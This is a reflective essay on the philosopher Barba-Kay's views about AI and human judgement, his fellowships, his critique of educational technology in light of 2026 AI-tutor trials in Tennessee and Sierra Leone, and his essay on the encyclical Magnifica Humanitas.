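The Point's reviewer adds that AI cannot "judge, deliberate or contemplate", so it can't tell anyone whether to go to war, whom to marry or what God is. The review doesn't quote Barba-Kay saying this, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because people could give up judging for themselves however well or badly machines judge.

The claim about machines looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did when the review came out in 2024. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, enough for a gold medal. Models have improved a great deal since. Solving such problems requires a kind of judgement about which approaches deserve more effort.

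A decision about war is less like a proof, because nobody can check the answer. But much of it consists of forecasting how long the fighting will last or who else will join in, and AI systems can make forecasts too. A chatbot will also compare two potential spouses for anyone who describes them, and may do so more tactfully than a friend would.

A defender of the reviewer could reasonably say that judging means committing oneself and living with the result, but this wouldn't limit what AI can work out. On this definition, a chatbot's advice about marriage, however wise, would not be a judgement because the chatbot isn't the one getting married. The same would be true of a human adviser's advice, since the decision belongs to the person getting married.

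Better machines make Barba-Kay's own worry more pressing, since people have less reason to think for themselves when a machine usually does it better. Mathematics would be an early place to look for the change he fears. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in 1994 that mathematicians really want understanding from a proof. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. If mathematicians are content with the computer's check, effectiveness will have displaced meaning as Barba-Kay describes, but if they spend years trying to understand why such proofs work, that will be evidence against his view.

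The reviewer also says that if people stop thinking, it will be because they have embraced robotic thinking, not because robots do all their intellectual work. This dismisses the simpler explanation too quickly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students had unrestricted use of OpenAI's GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The students with unrestricted use learned less because they let the machine do the work, and they don't seem to have adopted a new idea of intelligence.

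### The fellowships

After Deep Springs, Barba-Kay became a Distinguished Fellow at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and a Senior Fellow at UC San Diego's Institute for Practical Ethics. Harvard Kennedy School's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights also named him one of its seventeen Technology and Human Rights Fellows for 2025–26.

The Georgetown and San Diego posts appear to be current. The University of Chicago still listed both in July 2026, as did an author note in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, in August. The Harvard fellowship has almost certainly ended, since the Carr-Ryan Center selects new fellows each academic year and does not list him for 2026–27.

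The Harvard programme's theme is "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy: Who Knows, Who Decides?" Its directors are the philosopher Mathias Risse and Shoshana Zuboff, whose 2019 book made "surveillance capitalism" a common name for the business of collecting data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence what they do next. Barba-Kay had described much the same practice in his own book, but in 2022 he had also complained that blaming corporate greed excuses users too easily. In his Harvard project, he puts much more of the blame on companies. The two positions are compatible, because someone who stays up watching soccer clips has chosen to, while a pupil has to use whatever software the school has bought.

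### AI in American education

On his Harvard Kennedy School profile, Barba-Kay says he wants to understand how dependence on AI systems owned by corporations is changing "the political economy and philosophy of education". His subject is edtech, the commercial software and data systems that schools and universities use. He grants that its usual justifications, preparing students for a changing job market and keeping America competitive, are "substantial concerns", but he thinks edtech also does harm that people rarely notice.

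Barba-Kay argues that one harm of edtech is that it entrenches a view of education as the consumption and production of "informational content". Suppose a student has to write an essay on why the First World War began. Software that helps to produce a better essay faster is plainly an improvement if the essay is the point. But if the student is meant to weigh the evidence and come to a view, the software can defeat the purpose of the assignment while improving the essay.

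He also thinks edtech trains students to be users, people who work within the terms of a particular service. He would rather they learned to distinguish between what a technology can do and "higher human ends". A class on writing good instructions for a chatbot teaches students to use it well, but not to recognise when they shouldn't use it. Barba-Kay thinks this damages democracy too. He doesn't explain why in the profile, but his 2019 essay on the internet suggests a reason. He argued there that facts can't settle what a country should care about most, so citizens have to be able to argue about ends as well as means.

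All this is a plan for research, and Barba-Kay offers no evidence for it in the profile. The complaint about content is also much older than AI. In the late 1960s, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire was attacking the "banking" model of education, in which teachers deposit information in their students. Barba-Kay's use of "entrenching" leaves room for the problem to predate AI, but he would still have to show that software makes it worse than textbooks and standardised tests had.

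Two randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini raised mathematics scores by about 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students gained most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year from Khan Academy's practice software with an AI tutor, about the same as from the software alone. These findings matter to schools deciding whether to buy a tutor, and poor results weaken the usual case for edtech. But scores and grades measure how well students reached the goals of a course, and Barba-Kay asks whether those were the right goals. He could still object, even if the Tennessee trial had gone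 as well as the one in Sierra Leone, that the students had learned fractions without learning when to do without the software, though his own idea of education might be wrong even if both tutors had failed.

The trials are more useful for assessing his narrower claims, including the one about dependence. On 29 January 2026, in the second year of the Tennessee experiment, Khan Academy changed its tutor so that it opened by default while students practised. This meant an outside supplier had altered daily lessons in public schools partway through the year. Khan Academy is a non-profit, so schools can become dependent on a supplier even when it isn't trying to make money. In Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team and Fab AI asked teachers to use Google's product in half of their weekly mathematics lessons (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). A school that taught this way for years would find it hard to stop.

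The Tennessee students also used the tutor much as Barba-Kay might have predicted. Most of their messages were clicks on suggested prompts or one- or two-word answers to the tutor's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. This looks a lot like operating within the terms of a service. But the students were below grade level and in compulsory remedial sessions, and they may not ask a teacher many questions either. The experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the students' reluctance to ask for help.

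Cost is a harder problem for Barba-Kay. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee programme costs roughly $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A district that rejects the software probably won't offer seminars instead. Barba-Kay hopes to sketch principles for alternative curricula and "a post-digital, genuinely democratic education", but public schools with tens of millions of pupils would have to be able to afford them. St. John's and Deep Springs, where he studied and taught, would be hard to copy on that scale.

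He doesn't explain what "post-digital" means, either. It could mean an education without screens, which would fit his book's advice to stop using digital technology. Some education scholars use the word for a world in which digital tools are so ordinary that treating them as a separate subject no longer makes sense. A school would act very differently depending on which he means.

### The essay on *Magnifica Humanitas*

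In 2026 Barba-Kay also wrote an essay on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. The encyclical, from May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. A blogger quotes a passage of the essay on Bubbles, a site for commenting on blog posts, and the argument that follows comes only from that passage.

Barba-Kay discusses the idea that AI is not "inherently evil", a phrase apparently taken from the encyclical. He agrees that nobody can use AI only "to bomb and oppress", but points out that this is true even of nuclear weapons and machine guns. Hardly anything would count as inherently evil by that test, so passing it shows very little about a technology.

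The encyclical commends activities such as "reading stories to a child" and "offering company to an elderly person". Barba-Kay accepts that using Claude doesn't prevent anyone from doing these things. He thinks the conflict comes from what he calls "formal tendencies", by which he seems to mean the habits and expectations people pick up from using a tool repeatedly, whatever they use it for. For example, a daughter might have a chatbot draft her messages to her father in a care home. Each message saves her a few minutes and pleases him, and none of them keeps her from visiting. But after a year of this, a visit, which nobody can speed up, may start to feel like a poor use of an afternoon.

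He connects this with the "technocratic paradigm", a term from papal teaching for the habit of judging everything by technical efficiency. He writes that almost nobody idolizes AI, but that the paradigm is "a matter of habitual incentives that, once internalized, become practically imperative". He abandons the idea of an ordinary trade-off too easily, since an evening spent with a chatbot could have been spent reading to a child. Still, his argument explains why people can approve of each use of a tool but dislike the life that results.

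Barba-Kay adds that the Church "has not yet recognized heresies of form". A heresy is normally a false doctrine that someone asserts, but he presumably means that people can also live by one they would never assert, such as that efficiency matters most. But Pope Francis came close to this point in *Laudato Si'*, the 2015 encyclical that made the technocratic paradigm well known. He wrote that "technological products are not neutral", because they create a framework that conditions how people live. Perhaps Barba-Kay's complaint is that the Church sees the problem but still responds by recommending particular good activities, which doesn't change people's habits.

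The blogger wishes they understood what Barba-Kay means by "formal tendencies" and "heresies of form", but suspects that his thinking is similar to their own. The complaint is fair, and "habitual incentives" is no clearer, since an incentive is usually external to a person and a habit is acquired.

If Barba-Kay does mean habits, researchers can study them and may find good ones. According to Ghahramani, the share of students' questions in Sierra Leone that were about building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while the share that only sought solutions fell from 25% to 10%. The teachers probably deserve some of the credit, and eight weeks is a short time. But the students seem to have picked up a better habit while using AI, a possibility Barba-Kay doesn't consider in the quoted passage.
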